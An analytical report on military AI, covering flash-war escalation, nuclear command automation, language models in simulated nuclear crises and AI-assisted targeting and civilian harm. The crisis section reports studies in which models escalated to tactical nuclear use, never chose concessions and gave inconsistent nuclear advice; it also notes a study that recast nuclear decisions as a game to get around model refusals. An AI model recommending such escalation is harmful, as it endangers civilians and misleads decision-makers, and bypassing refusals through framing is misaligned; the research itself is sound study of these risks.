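Paul Scharre compares the second route to a stock-market crash. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour while trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre warned that battlefields have no such fail-safes and that a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash. He also made the comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, describing exchanges so fast that people struggle to control them.

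Speed alone doesn't make an exchange of attacks escalate. If each side answers every attack with 10% more force than it received, the attacks are about ten times as heavy after 24 exchanges. At one exchange an hour, this takes a day, which gives leaders time to telephone each other. At one a second, it takes 24 seconds. If each side instead answers with 10% less force, the fighting fades to 8% of its original level after 24 exchanges, however fast they come.

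Whether the fighting grows therefore depends on each side's rule for responding, while the speed of the systems determines whether anyone has time to intervene. But a cautious rule helps only if the sensors are accurate. If each side means to answer with 10% less force than it received but overestimates every attack by 20%, it answers with 8% more, and the fighting grows.

The comparison with markets overstates how fast physical war can escalate and understates how hard the damage is to undo. Programs can trade shares thousands of times a second, but armies have to move and reload their weapons. Rodriguez, in a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, notes that logistics limit the pace of physical war, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. A missile strike can't be reversed, whereas exchanges can cancel trades after a crash, as American exchanges did in 2010.

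A flash war therefore seems most plausible in cyberspace, or between air defences and drones that are already close together. Feldman and colleagues report that cyber defences often respond within milliseconds and that some specialists want them to counterattack as well. They think governments decide too slowly to manage such counterattacks, and that this pushes designers towards always-on systems that respond automatically. A cyber exchange could also lead to physical war. If a country's conventional and nuclear forces share communications, an attack on the shared network could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

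### The fear of losing too quickly

Speed can also change what leaders do before anything has gone wrong. Horowitz made this argument in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the abstract of a related talk, he draws on military history and classic research in security studies, so the argument is theoretical.

Fighting at machine speed can make a country win or lose a war faster, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, a summary of a seminar Horowitz gave. A government might fear losing a conventional war, or losing its leaders, before it could decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It could then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or let local commanders fire without further orders. Either policy makes a false alarm more dangerous.

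Horowitz himself gives several replies. The most important one is about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait to find out whether a warning is true before deciding whether to retaliate, even if the conventional fighting is fast, because its weapons will survive. Horowitz concludes that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously.

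AI could weaken that confidence if drones and sensors made it easy to track submarines and mobile launchers. But an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at once. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers would have only a 36% chance of destroying all 20, if the outcomes are independent. Horowitz adds that launchers move while the attacker organises a strike, and that tracking submarines would require very large numbers of sensors and better batteries as well as better software.

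Fast defence can also reduce the pressure to strike first. If a ship or air base can stop the first salvo, its commander has less reason to destroy the enemy's launchers before they fire. But the enemy may see the same defence as a threat, because a state that can block retaliation has less to fear from starting a war.

Horowitz also doubts that governments would hand over control. Leaders want to decide for themselves how far a conflict goes, and military planners already prepare for rapid conventional defeat. Part of his argument is that strict testing will keep unreliable AI out of nuclear systems, but that part is weaker now that the Pentagon has halved its operational test office.

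These replies apply least to states that doubt their weapons would survive. Horowitz thinks North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar reason. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Perimeter could have made leaders more patient, because retaliation would follow even if they died. But a sensor error combined with a broken communications link could have led to a nuclear launch. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

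### Language models in simulated crises

The third route, advice that favours force, is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask language models what they would do. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries for 14 turns, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases their arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

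That result doesn't show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues addressed this the same year by giving a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national-security experts and to language models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. The game had no nuclear options.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let models play against each other for longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not their scores.

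At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Even when losing, the models did no more to calm the crisis than use less force.

Twelve of the games in Payne's study had a deadline, after which the side that was behind lost. GPT-5.2's median peak on the escalation scale was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that research in simulated nuclear crises found a pronounced bias towards escalation under time pressure, but they don't name a study. If they mean Payne's, the claim is too broad, because Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline.

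Payne's deadlines also provide little evidence about hurried decisions, because they limited the number of turns in the game, not the time a model had to think. A player who is losing on the last turn has little to gain from restraint and doesn't have to fear retaliation. Payne acknowledges that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

Payne's games are more informative about accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was unintended. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Games averaged about 31 moves across both sides, so a chance of roughly 6% per move would explain that figure. If faster systems fit more moves into a crisis, they also create more chances for an accident. Payne writes in his main text that GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times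 because an accident raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum, but he writes in some footnotes that the model chose the maximum.

### How stable is the advice?

Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a military crisis, or asking about it again, changed models' decisions. Jensen and colleagues measured this for nuclear policy by giving eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and asking every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

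Each model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but the share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. All five answers to the same question matched only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Inconsistency matters more when staff are in a hurry, because they may ask a model only once. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers to the same question. An officer who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing that recommendation, and would not know that the model usually recommends something else. If five officers each ask once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them sees it. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but not whether a model is consistently too aggressive. Gemini was both the most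 consistent model on escalation and the one that chose nuclear use most often.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on dramatic wording. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding statements that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response significantly increased the rate for three of the eight models, by at most eight percentage points. Some differences between countries may be reasonable, since their nuclear doctrines differ.

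The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play the only country with nuclear weapons, which would win by using them. The game's history was identical in every language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

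These studies show that a model's advice can change with factors unrelated to the crisis, which is a good reason not to rely on a single answer. They can't show how often governments would go to war, because the tests had no real consequences and leaders would also hear from other advisers. The results also depend on which options the models were given. Jensen and colleagues' main test left out conditional negotiation, consulting allies and asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation. Systems with military data and instructions may behave differently from the public versions, and newer models may differ from both.

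### Human players

People can also escalate by accident when machines act quickly. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), experts played out a future conflict in East Asia between forces with many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they allowed their systems to signal resolve. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that such accidental escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

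Leaders might even automate to make a threat more believable. Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in survey experiments with British members of parliament and members of the public. According to Payne's summary of their 2025 findings, nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because those systems reduce human control. Horowitz's reply that leaders want to keep their options open is therefore incomplete, since giving up options can be a way to win a confrontation.

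### Measures that protect time

The most widely accepted limit is that humans should control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would stay in control of it, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea, whose 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control in November 2024.

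These commitments don't cover the steps before the final decision. A president can make that decision personally after one AI system has raised the alarm and another has listed the possible responses. Amoroso and colleagues want a treaty that extends human control to such decision-support systems or, failing that, rules in national doctrine and military manuals. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) explain in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* that speed is a poor goal for these systems because good command includes knowing when starting a battle would be disproportionate.

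An agreed delay would protect the time people have to decide more directly. Two states could promise not to launch on warning, or not to let automated systems fire across a border until an officer approves. The first promise is safe only for a state whose weapons can survive an attack. Both promises are hard to verify, because an inspector can see a launcher but not its software settings, which an officer could change within seconds.

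The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes battlefield circuit breakers, which would automatically restrict AI systems when fighting passes a set intensity. If two sides each answered the other with 10% more force, a breaker set at double the starting level would stop the exchange after eight rounds. Unlike a stock exchange, which can halt every trader at once, each army controls only its own breaker, so an enemy might attack just hard enough to trigger it and then exploit the pause. A practical version would probably stop counterattacks but leave missile defences running.

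Other measures help states to explain an accident. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration that sets shared norms for the responsible military use of AI but is not legally binding. According to Horowitz, 60 countries have endorsed it. He also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, though it had not been adopted when he wrote in spring 2026. States would share information about the systems they deploy, so that an accident would be less likely to look like an attack. Payne's players had no such channel, and an opponent saw only the violent move. A conversation between governments takes minutes at best, so it can interrupt an exchange of fire only if the automated systems on both sides have already paused.

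## Has AI-assisted targeting increased or reduced civilian harm?

Outside a nuclear crisis, civilians living near targets are the people most exposed to a faster targeting system. Nobody has yet shown whether AI has increased or reduced civilian deaths. These deaths rose in several campaigns where forces used AI, but those forces also struck more often or accepted more civilian deaths, and they rarely disclosed which strikes AI had contributed to.

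### What a fair test needs

A strike can kill civilians because the force misidentified its target, or because it hit the right target and killed people nearby. Let *e* be the share of strikes on misidentified targets, *w* the average number of civilians killed in each of those strikes, and *c* the average number killed in a strike on a correct target. Then

civilian deaths = strikes × (*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *c*).

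Better recognition software lowers the share of targets that are misidentified, and faster software allows more strikes. The number of bystanders a commander is willing to kill largely determines how many die in each strike on a correctly identified target. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes and misidentifies 10% of its targets. It kills three civilians in each mistaken strike and an average of 0.5 in each of the others, or 75 in all. If software halves the share of misidentified targets, the toll falls to about 63. If the commander also doubles the number of strikes and accepts twice as many bystander deaths per correctly identified target, the toll rises to 220.

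The total then almost triples even though the force misidentifies fewer of its targets. Part of the increase would still be due to the software if the staff couldn't have found 200 targets without it.

A fair test therefore needs the error rate of similar strikes without AI, the number of strikes, the casualties that commanders accepted in advance, and a record of where AI was used. Even the forces may lack that record. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven had helped to identify the targets of recent air strikes in Iraq. Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, says this was the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But when asked about AI's part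 in the strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

### How often people make mistakes

The largest official baseline comes from the US-led coalition against Islamic State. CJTF-OIR's *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report* (2019) counts 34,706 strikes in Iraq and Syria between August 2014 and October 2019, and at least 1,347 civilians killed unintentionally, or at least one death for every 26 strikes. This isn't a purely human baseline, because Maven was deployed to both countries in December 2017.

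It is also probably far too low. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 coalition strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted*, a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation, and found that one strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. A fair comparison of AI-assisted strikes with earlier ones therefore requires the same people to count civilian deaths in the same way in both periods. Using journalists' counts from the ground for one period and the military's counts for the other would make AI look far more harmful or far safer, depending on which period the journalists counted.

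Rare disasters also distort the averages. In March 2017, a single strike aimed at snipers brought down a building where civilians were sheltering. The United States accepted that the strike had killed 105 of them, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is about 8% of the coalition's total for five years. A new targeting system could look safer for a long time only because no such strike had happened yet.

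Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study of the Patriot shoot-downs, has spent much of his career researching why these mistakes happen. In his work on Afghanistan, he found that forces often killed civilians because they mistook them for fighters. He also found that drone strikes in the year from mid-2010 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Drones can watch a target for hours, but that did not guarantee better decisions.

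In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) used thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to classify how civilians come to harm. In one incident, a pilot wrongly linked information about a threat to a place where civilians and friendly troops were, and attacked them. More accurate object recognition would not have prevented this, because the pilot was mistaken about which place the information referred to.

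The Kabul strike of August 2021 shows that long surveillance can still lead to a mistaken strike. American staff followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, decided that he was preparing a bombing, and killed him and nine members of his family. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023) cites the Air Force Inspector General's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video contributed. According to Airwars, officials wrote in the military's inquiry that the surveillance feed had obscured the civilians, and other declassified files describe similar problems.

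Better identification could prevent only some civilian deaths. In a 2021 New York Times investigation of air strikes in Iraq and Syria, Khan found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents whose sites the newspaper visited, and that these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. On those figures, software that never misidentified a target would not have prevented about two thirds of the casualties. Most of these people were near a correctly identified target, and the military had either not noticed them or accepted the risk to them.

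Correctly identifying a target can increase the danger to others. Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 US and coalition air operations from 2007 to May 2025. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the largest share of civilian casualties came from attacks at night. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, explained that a suspect is easier to find at home, where his family is also likely to be.

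### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and the American news site The Intercept, is the most direct attempt to measure Maven's effect. Published in November 2026, it compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, a date that comes from Katrina Manson's book. The strike and casualty figures in this table come from a blog summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which takes them from The Intercept's text. The deaths per strike are calculated from these figures.

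| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 are due to more strikes and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

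The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The increase was from about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide more than a quarter of the time.

President Trump also loosened the rules shortly before Maven arrived, reportedly designating parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. The Intercept (2020) reports that this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians, though the White House would neither confirm nor deny it. Under President Obama, US forces could generally target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they threatened the United States. The new directive let them kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less checking between agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside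 the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*.

These looser rules applied throughout the two years after Maven arrived, but for only about nine months of the two years before. Strikes were also already increasing when Maven arrived near the end of Trump's first year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose reporting is archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in that first year, more than triple the number in the year before.

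The study can't separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. If the looser rules alone would have raised deaths per strike by 60%, Maven must have reduced them by about 17%. If the rules alone would have raised them by only 10%, Maven or some other change must have added about 20%. Maven may also have had little effect on strikes at first, since special operations troops in Somalia disconnected the early version.

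Counting is another weakness of the study. A UN analysis covering January 2016 to October 2017, nearly the same period as the study's first two years, found 74 air strikes by all forces, of which only 14 were "US supported". The UN blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the 57 civilian casualties, according to a newspaper article archived by News Sniffer. An analysis carried by Hiiraan Online warns that Airwars' broad criteria help to reveal covert American strikes but may also lead it to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States.

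The deaths in the study's two periods total at least 104. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 since 2007, but it counts only cases with fair or confirmed evidence, so the study probably includes weaker reports or newer records. The US military had confirmed five deaths.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), The Intercept's version, states that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to claims of a proven benefit, but a study of this size would probably have missed a moderate benefit, and it can't establish a moderate harm either.

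Shabibi gives an example from Syria of how detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat lost an arm, and the two friends with him in the vehicle died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

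This detection would count as a success in an accuracy test because there was a vehicle. But Maven didn't show who was inside, and a commander in the middle of a raid had little time to find out. Raising recall without adding a way to identify the people inside can therefore expose more civilians to attack.

### Two campaigns in Yemen

Two American campaigns against the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen, seem to offer a cleaner comparison because they were barely two months apart. Operation Poseidon Archer, the joint campaign with Britain under President Biden, involved 931 strikes in 358 days and reportedly killed 21 civilians, by one count. The Yemen Data Project counts 339 strikes in 53 days and at least 238 civilians killed in Operation Rough Rider, under President Trump in 2025.

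On these figures, strikes per day rose from 2.6 to 6.4, and deaths per strike from 0.02 to 0.70, a 31-fold increase. But the two strike counts can't be measuring the same thing, because the Yemen Data Project also says that its 339 strikes exceeded the total for the whole of Poseidon Archer, which the other count puts at 931. A "strike" can mean a single bomb, a target or a whole raid.

Other organisations' counts for Rough Rider differ just as widely. Airwars found that at least 224 civilians were killed and cites a count of more than 1,000 strikes. Yeni Yemen's *International Report* gives figures from ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts.

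| Count of Rough Rider | Strikes | Civilians killed | Killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen Data Project | 339 | at least 238 | 0.70 |
| ACLED | 461 | 131 | 0.28 |
| Airwars | more than 1,000 | at least 224 | about 0.2 |

A fairer comparison counts strikes in a similar way for both campaigns. If Poseidon Archer had fewer than 339 strikes and killed 21 civilians, it killed at least 0.06 civilians per strike, and Rough Rider killed at most about 11 times as many per strike. Using 931 strikes for Poseidon Archer and more than 1,000 for Rough Rider gives a factor of about ten. The increase in deaths per strike is still very large, but about a third of what the mismatched figures suggest. By either count, the number of strikes per day rose about sevenfold.

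Two attacks account for most of those deaths. The Pentagon accepts that it killed 80 civilians at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre. It acknowledges 153 deaths in the whole campaign, according to Common Dreams, so all but five came from these two attacks. Without the two attacks, Airwars' total falls to 76 deaths, or fewer than 0.08 per strike, still about three times the earlier rate.

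Most of the dead at Ras Isa worked at the port. An image classifier that correctly labelled every fuel tank there would not have saved them, because the port itself was the target. Poseidon Archer had concentrated on launchers, radars and weapons stores, where fewer civilians are likely to be. Airwars interprets the higher death rate as a sign that American policy had changed, The Guardian reports.

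US forces were already using Maven during Poseidon Archer, so the comparison also isn't between a campaign with AI and one without it. In February 2024, Moore told Bloomberg that Maven had also helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen. US forces may have relied on it more heavily in 2025, but nobody has published figures on its use in either campaign. The difference between the campaigns is therefore better evidence about targets and rules than about software.

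### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed claims about AI and civilian deaths concern Gaza and come mainly from Yuval Abraham's reporting for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, had said that the system produced 100 targets a day once the army activated it in 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza previously.

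In April 2024, Abraham reported that, according to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved the list for wide use after a manual check of several hundred names suggested that about 10% of the listings were wrong. On that estimate, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Some were police or civil defence workers whose patterns of communication resembled those of militants, and others had the same name as a militant or had acquired a militant's old phone.

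The error rate also depends on whom the army counts as a militant. If a reviewer accepts anyone with a loose connection to Hamas, the measured error rate will be low even though many of the people listed do not fight.

One officer recalled 20-second checks, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of staff time. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish in a little over two weeks. A large army could therefore have reviewed names for longer, at least for people it wasn't about to lose sight of.

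The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also says that human analysts make the final decisions and that these comply with the law of armed conflict. Its account partly overlaps with the officers', since a database that ranks people could produce what they called a target list. The main factual disputes are about how much officers relied on Lavender and how carefully they checked the names. Outsiders can't settle these disputes without the army's records.

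Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. Air & Space Forces Magazine, summarising the Washington Post's investigation, says the limit reportedly rose from one civilian to 15 for a high-level Hamas operative. Both reports describe a sharp rise in the limit, though they differ on the rank of the target it applied to. In December 2024 the New York Times reported a military order from the first day of the war that let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike.

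The limit on bystander deaths per strike can matter far more than classification errors. Suppose an army attacks 100 men at home, ten of whom are on the list by mistake, and each strike kills the target and five bystanders, all civilians. The 90 correct strikes kill 450 civilians, and the ten mistaken ones kill 60, including the ten targets. A perfect list would have prevented 60 of these 510 deaths, while cutting bystander deaths to one per strike would have prevented 400, even with the faulty list.

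AI could still have contributed to the larger number by supplying targets faster than analysts could. The Washington Post found that the army used AI to keep up the pace of strikes after exhausting its prewar target list. A high limit does the most damage when the army never runs out of targets. Israeli operations had killed more than 15,000 Palestinians by the end of November 2023, according to figures cited by the UN and repeated in *La mort par algorithme* (Moffett, 2026). That total doesn't show how many died in strikes on targets that software had nominated.

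### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, says it killed more than a hundred children, and other counts put the total dead above 175. According to press reports in March, a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces responsible. Officers had reportedly used outdated intelligence that still showed the building as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base.

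Some accounts blame AI for civilian deaths. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack that caused those deaths. Software generated that summary from a news article, and the OECD warns that entries don't represent its official views. The entry is evidence that people have made the claim, but it doesn't record what Maven recommended.

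No public investigation appears to have shown that AI selected the school or failed to flag it. The reported explanation is human error involving outdated data, which has caused mistaken strikes for decades. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff located the wrong building and databases didn't list the embassy at its current address. Software may still have contributed to the error at the school, for example if an officer didn't question an old record because a program presented it the same way as a new one.

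US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that pace may have made checking harder. But planners can check fixed targets long before a war starts. If they had 3,000 on file and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each with a recent satellite photograph, 20 analysts could finish in under two working weeks. If the press reports are right, investigators need to establish when somebody last checked the file on this building and whether anyone approving the strike could see that date.

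Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). The experiments on automation bias support their warning. At Minab, though, even a careful reviewer could have approved the strike if every source on the screen repeated the same outdated entry.

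### The case that AI reduces harm

Software could prevent some of these mistakes by searching for civilians as thoroughly as it searches for targets. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest using it to study civilians' daily movements, so that planners know when a street or building is likely to be busy. Margulies discusses technology that would warn of civilians who appear unexpectedly at a target. Either could help prevent casualties that better target identification would not.

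Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an existing Palantir tool, Collateral Concern Check, that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always uses the US military's global No Strike List of protected sites, and commanders can add other data, set the search radius and require several checks before a strike. Palantir concedes that the list can be out of date and suggests adding phone location data, recent photographs and reports from aid workers.

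Adding an independent source could greatly reduce the number of schools missed. If the official list omits 20% of schools and a second source omits a random 20%, using both would miss only 4%. A wider search, however, could produce warnings for almost every target, and staff may then start to ignore them. Doubling the radius quadruples the area and, in an evenly built-up town, roughly quadruples the number of warnings.

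Software could also improve damage estimates. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that works to reduce civilian casualties, suggests modelling how a weapon would affect water or power supplies and taking local building materials into account. Better estimates might lead planners to choose a smaller bomb or a different angle of attack, which could lower *c*, the number of deaths in strikes on correct targets, even if the force identified targets no better than before.

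Better information might make strict rules faster to apply. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations in Afghanistan, says planners told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. If software supplied that assurance sooner, commanders could act faster without relaxing the rule. Deptula also thinks strict rules can lead to deaths. He recalls that US forces passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of such rules, and asks how many people died as a result.

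So far the evidence for these benefits comes from demonstrations, expert judgement and studies of what might have prevented past incidents. No published trial shows that a force with such tools killed fewer civilians than a similar force without them. Bot Mutiny quotes a Palantir spokesperson telling Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted statement includes no figures. The mechanisms are plausible, and checking targets against an up-to-date list of schools needs so few resources that it is justified even before anyone has measured how many lives it saves.

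### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

Warnings about civilians are useful only if someone is responsible for acting on them. In 2022 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved an action plan to prevent and respond to civilian harm. A later Pentagon instruction, described in *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* (The Nation), directs the military to take several steps, including acknowledging the harm it causes. Congress also required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to develop training and doctrine.

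A Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Trump administration has tried to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law first. Airwars says the administration has abandoned many of its commitments to protect civilians and cut funding for critical posts. The cuts make any benefit from AI less likely, because the people in those posts would keep lists current, investigate mistakes and tell developers what the software had missed.

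The Pentagon still publishes the annual report on civilian casualties that Congress requires. In the August 2026 report, it accepted responsibility for the Yemen deaths. For one of the three incidents, it acknowledged killing five people in Sanaa, more than Airwars' estimate of three or four. Airwars calls the report a positive example, since few other armed forces publish anything similar. But 15 assessments of incidents in Yemen in 2025 were still pending, according to Responsible Statecraft, and acknowledging a death doesn't show whether software helped choose the target.

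### Feasible precautions and tempo

The law of war requires precautions that take time. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers these duties binding on all states as customary law, and the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

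"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A crew with 90 seconds to stop a missile can't be expected to consult a second database, but staff planning an attack on a building that has stood in the same place for ten years usually have time to do so.

The difficult legal question is whether a commander can make a precaution infeasible by choosing a high tempo. The argument for allowing this is that tempo has military value, and can save civilians if it lets a force destroy a missile site before the site fires. The argument against is that the duty to take feasible precautions would mean little if a commander could escape it by ordering more strikes than the staff had time to check. The second argument is stronger for fixed targets, especially when the force could add reviewers or check its files in advance.

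Software also changes what is feasible. When a search for nearby schools takes seconds, a commander who has the tool can hardly say there was no time to use it. Similarly, a force that saves hours elsewhere in the targeting cycle by using software can spend some of them on verification.

Houston Cantwell, a retired general, gave Air & Space Forces Magazine an example of a precaution that took time. In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s over an Afghan town when fighters in several buildings opened fire on an American convoy. He believed the rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but the bombs would also have destroyed nearby structures. The enemy fire wasn't causing serious damage, and a more suitable aircraft was close, so the pilots held back. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. If the convoy had been losing vehicles, Americans might have died during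 the same wait.

Deptula doubts such care would carry over to a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many at military sites far from civilians. A Pentagon official quoted in the same article disagrees, warning that using speed as an advantage creates "a much higher risk for civilians" and that jamming could divert weapons towards them. Checking every target file beforehand would be even more valuable in such a war, because there would be less time to do it once fighting began.

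International negotiations may not close this gap. In November 2026 states at a UN conference were considering whether to begin talks on an autonomous weapons treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's reporting, the working definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which would leave out Maven. The duty of precaution already applies to attacks planned with Maven. Because it falls on everyone who plans or approves an attack, a commander who sets a tempo of 500 strikes a day also has to provide enough people and time to check them.
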